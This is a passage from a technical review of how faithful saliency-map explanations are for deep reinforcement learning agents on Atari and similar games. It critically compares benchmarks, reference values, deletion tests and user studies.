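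| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | 62.8 | 59.2 | 45.7 | 15.6 |
| Seaquest | PPO | 34.3 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 8.7 |
| Enduro | PPO | 41.2 | 33.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 |
| VizDoom | DQN | 18.1 | 17.6 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| Highway-env | DQN | 25.8 | 24.4 | 22.1 | 25.6 |

VisionMask outperforms the other methods in every environment tested, but all three Atari agents use PPO. The DQN agents play a 3D shooter and a driving simulation, where VisionMask's lead over the next-best method shrinks to 0.5 and 0.2 points. The paper reports no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance. The reason for the smaller lead is also unclear, because the two environments have different graphics from Atari and, according to the paper's appendix, their networks differ from the standard DQN.

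VisionMask has another advantage because its training resembles the test. During training, the agent receives frames that are partly original and partly background, and the loss falls when it still chooses the same action. The insertion test uses the same kind of frames and background and also measures the probability of the chosen action. The feature loss resembles the deletion test in a similar way. SARFA's maps come from blurring one small region at a time, so they aren't optimised for frames that are mostly background. The researchers scored the maps on frames held back from training, which rules out simple memorisation but doesn't remove this advantage.

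Their accuracy measure favours learned masks even more. It blends each frame with the background according to the map's values and checks whether the agent still chooses the same action. VisionMask scores 98.7 per cent on Ms. Pac-Man and SARFA 42.4. But SARFA's values are saliency scores that were not designed to set brightness. If most of them are low, the blended frame is nearly empty, even if the map ranks the pixels well.

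The choice of reference value may explain part of VisionMask's lead over Explainer. On Super Mario Bros, again with a PPO agent, VisionMask scored 67.6 on insertion and Explainer scored 49.0. Filling VisionMask's gaps with black instead of the background lowered its score to 51.7. The feature loss made almost no difference to insertion on that game, while adding the area loss raised the score by about 11 points.

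Any learned mask could also encode the agent's action in its shape. The masking network takes the whole frame as input, so it could learn to predict the action and produce a shape that triggers it. The masked frame would then lead to the right action even if the mask hid the parts of the frame that the agent normally relies on. Fong and Vedaldi's check with simplified masks would help, because blurring and thresholding a mask should destroy a signal that depends on fine detail.

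The appendix to *Why the Agent Made that Decision* reports more direct checks of a few maps. In one Seaquest frame, the oxygen bar received 54 per cent of the importance as the submarine was about to dive. When the researchers erased half the bar, the agent stayed at the surface. This supports the map for that frame, but a few chosen examples cannot show how often the maps are right. The researchers also showed VisionMask maps to 63 people and report that over 89 per cent found them helpful. That measures how convincing the maps are, and the participants saw no maps from other methods.

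### Masks trained together with the agent

Other methods build the mask into the agent and train both at once, so unlike masks trained against a frozen agent, they cannot explain an agent that already exists. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) puts one mask in the policy branch of an A3C agent and another in its state-value branch. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents two designs for Q-learning agents, Q-Mask and R-Mask.

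| Method | Agent | Agent's weights while the mask is learned | Explains an existing agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | PPO | Frozen | Yes |
| VisionMask | PPO and DQN | Frozen | Yes |
| Itaya and colleagues | A3C | Trained with the mask | No |
| Q-Mask | Q-learning | Trained with the mask | No |
| R-Mask | Q-learning | Trained with the mask | No |

Lu and colleagues' agents learn a separate Q-function for each kind of reward and add their outputs to choose an action. In Gopher, for example, one kind of reward comes from hitting the gopher and another from filling its holes. Each kind has its own mask, which multiplies the network's convolutional features instead of the pixels. Training penalises masks that are large or overlap. It also encourages the features to stay the same when the code partly removes the score display, which Lu and colleagues treat as irrelevant to the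 agent's decisions.

In Q-Mask, each Q-function receives only the features that its mask lets through, so the mask shows which features that Q-function can use. In R-Mask, the masked features go to a network that predicts the immediate reward, while the Q-functions receive all the features. An R-Mask map therefore describes the reward prediction, and the Q-values may depend on features that the map hides.

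Lu and colleagues tested R-Mask by comparing the choices the agent made with full features to those it made with masked features. The choices matched in 85 per cent of cases in Gopher but only 66 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the penalties on mask size and overlap, the match in Ms. Pac-Man rose to 88 per cent, but the masks then kept 93 per cent of the state by the paper's measure.

Training the agent along with the mask also makes the size penalty less meaningful. On Ms. Pac-Man, Q-Mask's masks kept only 0.03 per cent of the state by the same measure, yet the agent still earned about two-thirds of the return of a version without the penalties. This may be because the layers after the mask can adjust their weights to compensate, which a frozen agent's layers cannot do. If a mask dims every feature by a factor of 1,000, weights 1,000 times as large restore the signal. The mask then looks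 almost empty, although the Q-function still receives the information.

Q-Mask did better than R-Mask in a toy game where the researchers knew which inputs mattered. An agent on a 4 by 4 grid gains 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for meeting a monster, and it receives the coordinates of all three. The Q-function for the treasure should ignore the monster's coordinates, and vice versa. Q-Mask's average error was 0.51 and R-Mask's was 1.91. Lu and colleagues count anything below 1 as effective. They had no known answer for Gopher, so they judged the masks by eye and preferred R-Mask's.

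## Measured fidelity of the maps on Q-networks

Two studies from 2022 measured how faithful saliency maps of Atari Q-networks are. Huber and colleagues benchmarked perturbation methods by restoring hidden pixels in the order each map ranked them and recording the network's outputs. Helmboldt's master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, compared gradient and perturbation methods by erasing the top-ranked pixels while the agent played and recording its score. The benchmark's rankings of the methods depend on which output is measured and what replaces the hidden pixels, and the thesis relies on single games.

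### The benchmark's agents and settings

Huber and colleagues trained DQNs on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite. DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly, so the benchmark includes strong and weak agents. For 1,000 states from each game, they drew maps with seven variants of saliency methods, namely occlusion, the blur score from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, SARFA, RISE, and LIME with each of three segmentation algorithms.

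Every method has settings, such as the size and colour of the square in occlusion. Researchers often adjust these until the maps look reasonable, which favours plausible maps over faithful ones. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept the ones with the best insertion scores. Trying each combination on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so they used ten varied states from Pac-Man. As a check, they ranked 28 versions of occlusion on the ten states and on all 1,000, and the two rankings correlated at about 0.95.

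Huber and colleagues also limited each method to about three seconds per map, which ruled out some of the best settings. On their tuning scale, SARFA with black circles scored 7.03 at radius one but only 1.46 at radius two, the best setting within the limit. The benchmark therefore compares the methods at similar computing times rather than at their best settings. Settings that suit Pac-Man may also work less well on the other three games.

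### Weight randomisation and the blur score

Huber and colleagues ran the weight-randomisation test on all the methods, using the same three similarity measures as the earlier test of relevance maps on Pac-Man. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on each measure, so a high score indicates that two maps are similar.

Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps changed in pixel rank order and structure, but their edges stayed much the same. The researchers attribute this to LIME's superpixels, which depend only on the frame. The borders between these patches therefore stay in the same places even if every weight in the network is random.

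The blur score did worse, because its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which turns the 512 hidden units into Q-values. They tried two modifications to find out why. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action's Q-value, as occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the learned weights.

Huber and colleagues explain that a score over all the actions responds to any general change in the output layer. A short calculation supports this. Let Δhⱼ be the change in hidden unit j when a region is blurred. The Q-value of action b then changes by

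ΔQ(b) = Σⱼ w(b,j) · Δhⱼ,

where w(b,j) is the weight from unit j to action b. The blur score is half the sum of the squares of these changes. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance v, the expected score for n actions is

½ · n · v · Σⱼ (Δhⱼ)².

A region that strongly affects the hidden units will tend to score highly even with random output weights. It will probably also score highly with the trained weights, so the two maps look alike. The change in the chosen action's Q-value averages zero under random weights, and its sign and size vary between sets of weights.

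The successful modification used only the chosen action's Q-value in the score, but it also stopped squaring the changes. Huber and colleagues credit the focus on one action, although their experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. Testing a version that squares the change in only the chosen action's Q-value would show how much the sign contributes.

### Insertion scores with black replacement

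For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues started from either an all-black frame stack or uniform random noise and restored 84 pixels per step. After each step, they recorded the chosen action's advantage and its Q-value divided by its Q-value for the intact frame. For comparison, they ran the test on maps that ordered the pixels randomly.

The table shows the average scores with black replacement. The LIME column gives the highest of its three variants.

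| Game | Output | Occlusion | Blur score | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man | Advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout | Advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
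| Frostbite | Advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders | Advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA has the highest advantage score in every game except Breakout, but occlusion has the highest Q-value score in Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME has the highest in the other two games. This fits the way SARFA and occlusion work, since occlusion measures the fall in the Q-value, including the part that all actions share, while SARFA's softmax cancels that part. The method with the best Q-value score is often the wrong one for explaining the agent's choice.

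The scores vary widely between states. SARFA averages 1.70 in Pac-Man (standard deviation 0.8), and LIME averages 7.48 in Breakout (standard deviation 9.6). If the 1,000 states were independent, the standard error of each average would be about 32 times smaller than the standard deviation. States from the same stream of play resemble each other, so the true standard error is larger than this estimate. SARFA's lead over the random map in Pac-Man is still far too large to be due to chance. Small differences between methods are less certain, especially in Breakout, where the spread is widest.

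### Why a Q-value score can exceed 1

If the Q-value rose steadily from zero to its value for the intact frame, the insertion score would be below 1. Occlusion's score of 5.65 in Frostbite therefore suggests that the network assigned partly restored frames, on average, more than five times the Q-value of the intact frame. A few states with intact-frame Q-values near zero could inflate this average, because the test divides by those values.

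The order in which pixels return can also push the score above 1. In an invented Pac-Man state, the Q-value is 12 on a black screen. Pellets add 4 and a ghost subtracts 6, so the intact frame has a Q-value of 10. A map that keeps the sign of each effect ranks the pellets first, so the Q-value goes from 12 to 16 and then to 10 as the objects return. A map based on the size of each effect ranks the ghost first, so the Q-value goes from 12 to 6, then to 10. The second map gets the lower insertion score, even though it correctly identifies the ghost as the object with the largest effect.

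Insertion tests on Q-values therefore give higher scores to maps that reveal threats last. This favours occlusion over the blur score, because only occlusion keeps the sign of the change in Q-value, and it may partly explain the blur score's low results. Measuring how far the Q-value is from its original level after each step, instead of how high it is, would remove this advantage.

### How the reference value reverses the ranking

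With black replacement, the saliency maps beat the random maps in 54 of 56 comparisons across seven variants, four games and two outputs. With random noise, they did so in only 21. For the advantage output with random noise, the random maps had the highest average score in two games. They scored 0.40 in Frostbite, against 0.38 for the best saliency method, and 0.89 in Space Invaders, against 0.87. These leads are tiny compared with standard deviations of about 1.2 and 4, so they show only that the saliency maps did no better than chance, not that a random order is better.

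The settings in the main comparison were part of the problem. Occlusion and SARFA both used black to make their maps. Huber and colleagues repeated the tests with grey for occlusion and blur for SARFA, and changed no other settings.

| Score | Method | Test with black | Test with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite, Q-value | Occlusion with black | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | Occlusion with grey | 0.50 | 3.54 |
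| Frostbite, Q-value | Random map | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | SARFA with black | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | SARFA with blur | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

In Frostbite, changing the colour of the squares used for occlusion took it from the best method to no better than chance, but with random noise the same change made it the best method.

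One likely reason is how the tests treat the background. In a game with a black background, an insertion test that starts from black already has the background right, so only the bright pixels matter. A test that starts from noise must restore the background too, so the score depends partly on which noisy areas the map ranks first. Occlusion with black gives a score of zero to any square that is already black, so it cannot rank those squares against each other. A grey square changes a black background, and grey is also the average brightness of the noise.

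In most of the researchers' tests, blur behaved like grey, doing better with noise than with black. They had expected blur to be less sensitive to this choice, since *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* used it partly to avoid picking a colour.

The reversal was not complete. In Space Invaders, SARFA with blur scored 0.44 for the advantage in the test with black, below the 0.59 it scored with black circles but well above the 0.29 of the best other method. SARFA's focus on the choice of action therefore helped even when its reference value did not match the test's. Breakout was also an exception, since changing from black to grey occlusion slightly lowered the Q-value score in the test with noise.

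RISE depended least on the type of replacement, beating the random maps in 14 of its 16 comparisons. However, occlusion and SARFA scored much higher than RISE when their reference values matched the test's.

Using the same reference value in the test and the method makes the test easier to pass, because the test then alters frames in much the same way as the method did to make the map. Huber and colleagues left out deletion tests for this reason, but their insertion tests partly share the weakness. They conclude that each map shows something narrower than what mattered most to the agent. In a game with a black background, for example, SARFA with black circles shows which visible objects affected the choice of action. They advise researchers to decide on a question first, then choose a method and reference value that suit it.

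### Deleting pixels during play

Helmboldt tested saliency maps on two double DQNs that played Breakout. Both agents had the same standard network, but only one was trained with a signal that losing a life ends an episode. That agent averaged 380 points and the other 38. The frames left out the top of the screen, so neither agent could see the score.

At every step of a game, the code drew a saliency map of the highest Q-value and painted the top-ranked pixels black. The agent then chose its action from the altered frames. Helmboldt ran one game for each method and deletion level, up to about 10 per cent of the screen, and recorded the level at which the agent first fell to 5 per cent of its normal performance, which for the stronger agent is about as bad as moving at random.

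| Method | Agent scoring 38 | Agent scoring 380 | What the deletions mostly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% | The ball and parts of the paddle |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% | A patch of bricks on the right |
| Plain gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% | The ball in some frames, and a few lower bricks |
| Grad-CAM times plain gradients | 1.6% | 2.4% | Small areas, sometimes including the ball or paddle |
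| LIME (Felzenszwalb) | 2.0% | 4.6% | Strips of middle and upper bricks |
| LIME (Quickshift) | Never | 1.4% | Middle or upper bricks |
| Grad-CAM | Never | 2.7% | The top edge for the weaker agent, large patches for the stronger |
| SmoothGrad | Never | Never | Mostly empty background |

With relevance propagation, deleting only 21 pixels brought the weaker agent below the threshold, and deleting 35 did so for the stronger one. The stronger agent stayed below the threshold at every higher level of deletion. Each level was a separate game, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

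The test shows that the method reliably finds the ball, which is essential to playing Breakout. But a program that located the ball with a template, without using the network, would pass the same test. The result also applies to a particular version of relevance propagation, Helmboldt's. This version keeps negative contributions, unlike the z⁺ and argmax versions that other researchers used on Atari, and it treats every pixel as equally bright in the first layer.

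SmoothGrad did much worse than the plain gradients it averages. Helmboldt suggests that the added noise puts bright pixels in the empty area below the bricks, where normally only the ball appears. One would expect this problem on a black background. The map then highlights empty space, and painting those pixels black changes nothing because they are already black. The test may be slightly unfair to SmoothGrad, because an empty area can matter if a ball appearing there would change the Q-value. But plain gradients can also highlight empty areas, and they still highlighted the ball often enough that painting over the highlighted pixels ruined the agent's play.

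For the weaker agent, deletion based on Grad-CAM removed a strip along the top of the screen, just above the bricks. Stretching the 7 × 7 grid shifts the map outward, which may have caused this, but Helmboldt did not test a corrected map.

### Single games and first crossings

A single game of Breakout is a noisy measure of fidelity. The weaker agent sometimes scored twice its usual total after pixels selected by SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM were deleted. Helmboldt suggests that the deletions may have improved its play by accident, but normal variation between games could also explain the higher scores.

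Recording the first time an agent falls below the threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose deletion left the agent with a 10 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold at every level. With levels 0.1 percentage points apart, the chance of at least one such score by 1.6 per cent would be 81 per cent. This could explain the result for Grad-CAM times plain gradients on the weaker agent, which fell below the threshold at 1.6 per cent but scored above it in most of the later games.

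The difference between RISE (1.4 per cent) and plain gradients (1.5 per cent) is therefore not meaningful. Relevance propagation's lead on the stronger agent and SmoothGrad's failure are more convincing, because they hold across many levels of deletion. Averaging several games per level and comparing the whole curves would show whether the other differences are real.

The two studies also produced different rankings of the methods they share. In the benchmark's Breakout test with black replacement, LIME with Felzenszwalb segmentation had the highest Q-value score, followed by LIME with Quickshift and then RISE. For Helmboldt's stronger agent, LIME with Felzenszwalb was the worst of the three, and RISE and LIME with Quickshift tied. The studies used different settings, with 1,000 masks for RISE in the benchmark and 8,000 in the thesis. They also measured different things, since the pixels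 that raise a Q-value are not necessarily the ones an agent needs to keep scoring.

### Ball or bricks?

In Helmboldt's tests, gradient methods and relevance propagation mostly highlighted the ball, the paddle and the lower bricks, while RISE and LIME highlighted bricks further up. Deleting either set of pixels could ruin the agent's play, even when the ball and paddle were still visible. Helmboldt concludes that both kinds of map are correct and recommends using relevance propagation together with RISE.

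Gradient maps can differ from RISE and LIME maps without either being wrong, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, while RISE and LIME remove large areas. Removing a whole patch of bricks could change the predicted reward a lot, even if no single brick pixel has a large gradient. All the maps also explained the raw Q-value, which includes the state value. The remaining bricks are a good guide to how many points are still available, so one would expect them to appear on these maps.

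It is harder to explain why the agents played so badly without the bricks. Helmboldt suggests that the agents use certain bricks as reference points.

However, the altered frames were unlike anything the agents had seen in training. The code drew a new map at every step, so the hole in the wall could move or change shape between steps, whereas in a normal game a missing brick stays missing. The agent may have failed because it could not handle a flickering wall rather than because it needed those bricks.

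Deleting a patch of the same size from another part of the wall would help separate these explanations. If any hole ruined the agent's play, RISE would not have identified the bricks that mattered most. The thesis does not include this comparison or a curve for randomly chosen pixels. *EvalAttAI* (2023), a study of image classifiers, counts a map as good only if deleting its top pixels lowers accuracy much faster than deleting random ones.

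### Altered frames and further tests

Insertion and deletion tests on image classifiers have the same problem with unfamiliar images. *EvalAttAI* warns that these tests may introduce errors because the models were not trained to interpret missing or replaced pixels. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports that such images often make poor maps look better than good ones, depending on how much of the image has changed.

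Unrealistic altered frames affect the benchmark more than the best results in the thesis. An insertion test begins with a blank or noisy screen, and many of its steps use frames that are still mostly hidden. Some of the benchmark's agents gave such screens large negative Q-values, which is why several average scores were negative. With relevance propagation, deleting less than 1 per cent of the screen was enough to reach Helmboldt's threshold, so the altered frames were much closer to real ones.

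Neither study tested guided backpropagation or masks optimised separately for each frame. Helmboldt's "Guided GradCAM" multiplies Grad-CAM by plain gradients instead of guided ones. The benchmark covers only perturbation methods, so the results for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and relevance propagation all come from the thesis, which tested them on a single game.

A non-exhaustive search of the literature from 2023 to 2026 found no direct replication of either study. The closest later work found was *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Its software includes DQNs for Breakout and Pong and five methods for explaining them: the blur method, SARFA, integrated gradients and two methods based on Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs that produced it. It also includes recorded play, with 3,776 examples for Breakout and 4,000 for Pong.

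XRL-Bench measures fidelity by altering either the most or the least important parts of the input and comparing the agent's outputs before and after. Helmboldt deleted only the top pixels, so a map that ranked the ball first but put the paddle near the bottom could do well in that test. Altering the supposedly unimportant pixels would reveal the mistake. XRL-Bench also measures stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Stability alone is weak evidence, since a map that always highlighted the middle of the screen would be perfectly stable. For the masking tests, XRL-Bench suggests zeros as one possible reference value. Zeros are black on Atari frames, so anyone using the software should repeat the tests with another value to see whether the ranking changes.

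Maier and colleagues argue that researchers should test explanation methods on a system whose workings they fully know. They propose their differentiable version of the Atari console, where a researcher could compare a method's explanation with the program that produced the screen. Such a test could expose a faulty method, but it would not show how well the method explains a DQN's learned weights. Cutting some of a DQN's connections before training, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did with a classifier, would come closer to showing that.

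## From a saliency map to a claim about behaviour

A person can draw a false conclusion from an accurate saliency map. Suppose a map of a Breakout agent marks a gap in the brick wall, and the network's output does depend on those pixels. The claim "the agent aims at the tunnel" goes much further, because it implies that the agent recognises tunnels, moves the paddle to send the ball into them, and would do the same if the tunnel were somewhere else. Insertion and deletion tests check only whether the highlighted pixels affect the output, so passing them does not support the rest of the claim.

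Researchers often infer an agent's behaviour from a saliency map. When Greydanus and colleagues watched an A3C agent play Breakout, the far left of the wall suddenly lit up on the blur map of the state value and stayed lit for about 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. The map shows a sudden change in what the value estimate depends on, but the agent might have been sending the ball to the left long before the map changed.

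### How often researchers test their claims

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed 90 papers that cite the first gradient, blur, object and attention maps for Atari agents. Eleven of these papers used saliency maps as evidence about an agent, making 46 claims in total. All 46 claims interpret the highlighted areas as what the agent is focusing on. Forty also offer an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three come with further experimental evidence.

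All three tested claims concern agents that estimate Q-values. Annasamy and Sycara's maps suggested that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent did not eat it. When they rearranged the enemies in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues generated Seaquest screens that maximised each action's Q-value. Screens with low oxygen appeared for every action, which suggested that the agent had not learned why it needed to surface. When they watched the agent play, it mostly died of suffocation.

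The papers tested three of their 46 claims, or 7 per cent. That figure is low partly because 17 of the claims come from a single paper that tested none of them. Two of the 11 papers tested at least one claim.

Some claims would be hard to test as worded. Atrey and colleagues give the example of Zahavy and colleagues' claim that a diver in Seaquest was "misunderstood as an enemy" by the agent. They recommend a standard form for such claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The diver claim could then become a prediction that the agent fires at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same position.

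### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Most perturbation methods change the agent's input image but not the state of the game. For example, blurring the ball does not move it. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion and distinguish it from changes to the game itself.

| Change | Pixels | State of the game | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Different | Same | Same | Blurring part of the screen |
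| Semantics-preserving | Different | Different | Same | Mirroring the Breakout wall, including its tunnel |
| Fat-hand | Different | Different | Different | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention changes more than the researcher intended. A claim about tunnels should hold wherever the tunnel is, so a researcher needs a semantics-preserving change to test it.

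Atrey and colleagues made such changes with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. The game draws the new screen itself, which avoids the grey squares and smudges of pixel-level methods. They trained A2C agents with the standard convolutional network on Breakout and Amidar, and computed gradient, blur and object saliency maps for the same altered states.

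### The mirrored tunnel

The Breakout hypothesis was that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. In one frame, the blur map strongly marked the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall left to right in one version, and mirrored the ball and paddle too in another. The tunnel did not keep its saliency in either version.

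The researchers also slid the bricks sideways. The tunnel's saliency weakened as the bricks moved left and grew as they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they then moved the ball and paddle to the far left too, but this did not restore the pattern. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was, and that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

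The original map may still be correct. After the convolutional layers, the network has separate weights for each position on the screen, so it may respond to a tunnel on one side and ignore the same tunnel on the other. An agent that always digs in the same place has had little chance to learn about tunnels elsewhere. If the network ignores the mirrored tunnel, a map that leaves that tunnel dark is accurate, and the human was wrong to generalise from one tunnel to all of them.

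Atrey and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with this, since they mainly criticise the inferences people draw from the maps. But they assume that a learned policy will respond the same way whenever the meaning of the scene stays the same, which may be false even if the maps are faithful. The game could draw the mirrored screen, but the agent may not have seen anything like it in training.

The experiment measured the tunnel's saliency but not where the agent sent the ball. Letting the agent continue playing from the mirrored state would help distinguish the possible explanations.

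| Is the moved tunnel salient? | Does the agent send the ball there? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent may well aim at tunnels |
| Yes | No | The network responds to the tunnel, but not by aiming at it |
| No | Yes | The map missed the tunnel, or the agent relies on something else |
| No | No | The agent does not generalise, and the map may be right |

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

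In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the agent has to travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues were surprised that the maps often marked the score display as strongly as the agent's own sprite. They hypothesised that the agent had learned to use the score to guide its route, which would help it follow similar paths in every game.

They tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. Over the first 1,000 steps, all four changes reduced the agent's rewards to some degree, typically because it died earlier. The saliency of the score display over time stayed close to normal.

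The changes in reward and saliency were only weakly correlated, with coefficients no higher than 0.29 for any type of map. According to the paper's text, only one of the four correlations for the object maps is significant, but the appendix gives very small p-values for three. The correlations are small either way, and Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency alone does not determine how the agent behaves.

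But this experiment also supports the maps. They marked the score as important, and changing the score made the agent play worse, though the maps could not show how the agent used it. There is also no reason to expect the score display to become less salient when its digits are wrong, because a network can depend as heavily on a false score as on a true one.

The third hypothesis was that enemies are salient because the agent has learned to identify nearby ones so it can avoid them. This came from watching the maps, where nearby enemies seemed brighter. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and compared the saliency of each of the five enemies with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the saliency again. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient.

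| Map | Correlation with distance in normal play | Correlation after moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blur | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 for all five enemies |

On the blur maps, closer enemies were somewhat more salient in normal play, so the impression had some basis. However, distance explained at most about 10 per cent of the variation in salience, and moving the enemies had little consistent effect on it. Something else that varies with distance, such as the player's position in the maze, may have produced the pattern.

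The gradient result after moving the enemies is harder to trust. The appendix reports a correlation of exactly 0 and a p-value of 0 for every enemy. A regression can't produce both, because a correlation of 0 has a p-value of 1. The maps may have been blank, or the calculation may have failed.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to come up with hypotheses, not to confirm them. They describe their choice of agent as arbitrary, and their correlations may not carry over to a DQN. But for any network, showing that certain pixels matter does not establish that the agent is aiming.

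### A planted hint

Researchers have also used the maps to find something they could not see by watching an agent play. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint" pixels to the top of each frame and set their brightness to show which action a strong expert agent was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to copy the expert. They trained control agents the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels.

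After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by their play. Blur maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games, because the agents with real hints relied on the hint pixels. Both groups had similar pixels in the same place, so a method that only traced shapes would have marked them for both.

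Huber and colleagues doubted that planted features could work for game-playing agents, which have no labelled dataset. Greydanus and colleagues solved this problem by using the expert's moves as labels, but this choice limits their result because their agents learned by imitation and not from rewards. In a DQN trained on rewards, a hint that indicates the best action would help the network rank the actions but would provide little information about future reward. A saliency map of the advantage should therefore highlight the hint more strongly than a map of the state value.

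Blur maps also helped Greydanus and colleagues investigate an A3C agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The maps did not mark the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the game's rewards. They found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so it had no direct penalty to learn from. Atrey and colleagues suggest using saliency maps this way, as clues to facts that someone can check separately.

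### What viewers learn from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a hinted agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who correctly chose the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent. With the maps, 67.7 per cent said that the hinted agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents a second time. The task was also unusually easy to solve with a map, because the hinted agent relied on pixels that were not part of the game.

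Iyer and colleagues asked people whether an object saliency map matched a video clip of Pac-Man. The participants were right 56.5 per cent of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5 per cent in the second. Guessing would give 50 per cent if half of the pairs matched. This shows that people can learn to link the maps to the scenes, but a map that only copied the objects on the screen would pass the same test.

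The largest of these studies used a custom strategy game instead of Atari. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with a separate Q-value for each of six kinds of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort. The agent added these Q-values to decide which quarter of the map to attack. The researchers made the saliency maps by altering the properties of objects, for example by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy.

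The 124 participants had no background in AI. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the six Q-values, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. After watching the agent make 14 decisions, participants described how it worked. Those who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005).

Most of this benefit may have come from the bars. Anderson and colleagues found a significant difference between everyone who saw the bars and everyone who did not (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086). Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen saliency maps, but a split that uneven could easily happen by chance.

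The participants also tried to predict each decision before seeing the explanation for it. Their accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve with practice. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for all the other groups combined.

Anderson and colleagues used saliency maps that showed how much the Q-values changed when an object changed. They told participants that a map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is easy to understand but misleading. The network receives the whole screen at every step, and this can include objects that don't affect the Q-values.

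Huber, Weitz and colleagues also studied how people use their relevance maps for Pac-Man agents. They combined the maps with strategy summaries, which show an agent's behaviour in selected states. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that saliency maps fell short in that study as explanations of individual actions. It replaces the maps with a breakdown of rewards, much like Anderson and colleagues' bars. The maps themselves may have been part of the problem, because the weight-randomisation test revealed a weakness in them.

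These studies differ too much in their maps and tasks to give a single answer. In Puri and colleagues' chess study, SARFA maps helped players, while maps of the fall in the Q-value made them do worse than they did with no map. The question of whether saliency maps help people may therefore be too broad.

### Comparing maps with human gaze

Researchers can measure many maps and look for patterns instead of asking people to interpret individual maps. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the blur maps of PPO agents with where expert players look in six Atari games, using five agents for each setting and 100 frames per game. The agents reached states the experts had not played, so the researchers trained a network on recorded eye movements to predict human gaze in any frame.

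The correlation between the agents' maps and predicted gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards, so more than half of the final similarity was present before the agents had learned anything. Rosynski and colleagues' maps of early training lacked such a comparison with untrained networks, although this one concerns a different method and kind of agent. Some of the untrained agents' maps already highlighted visually prominent objects, so sensible-looking highlights are weak evidence of learning.

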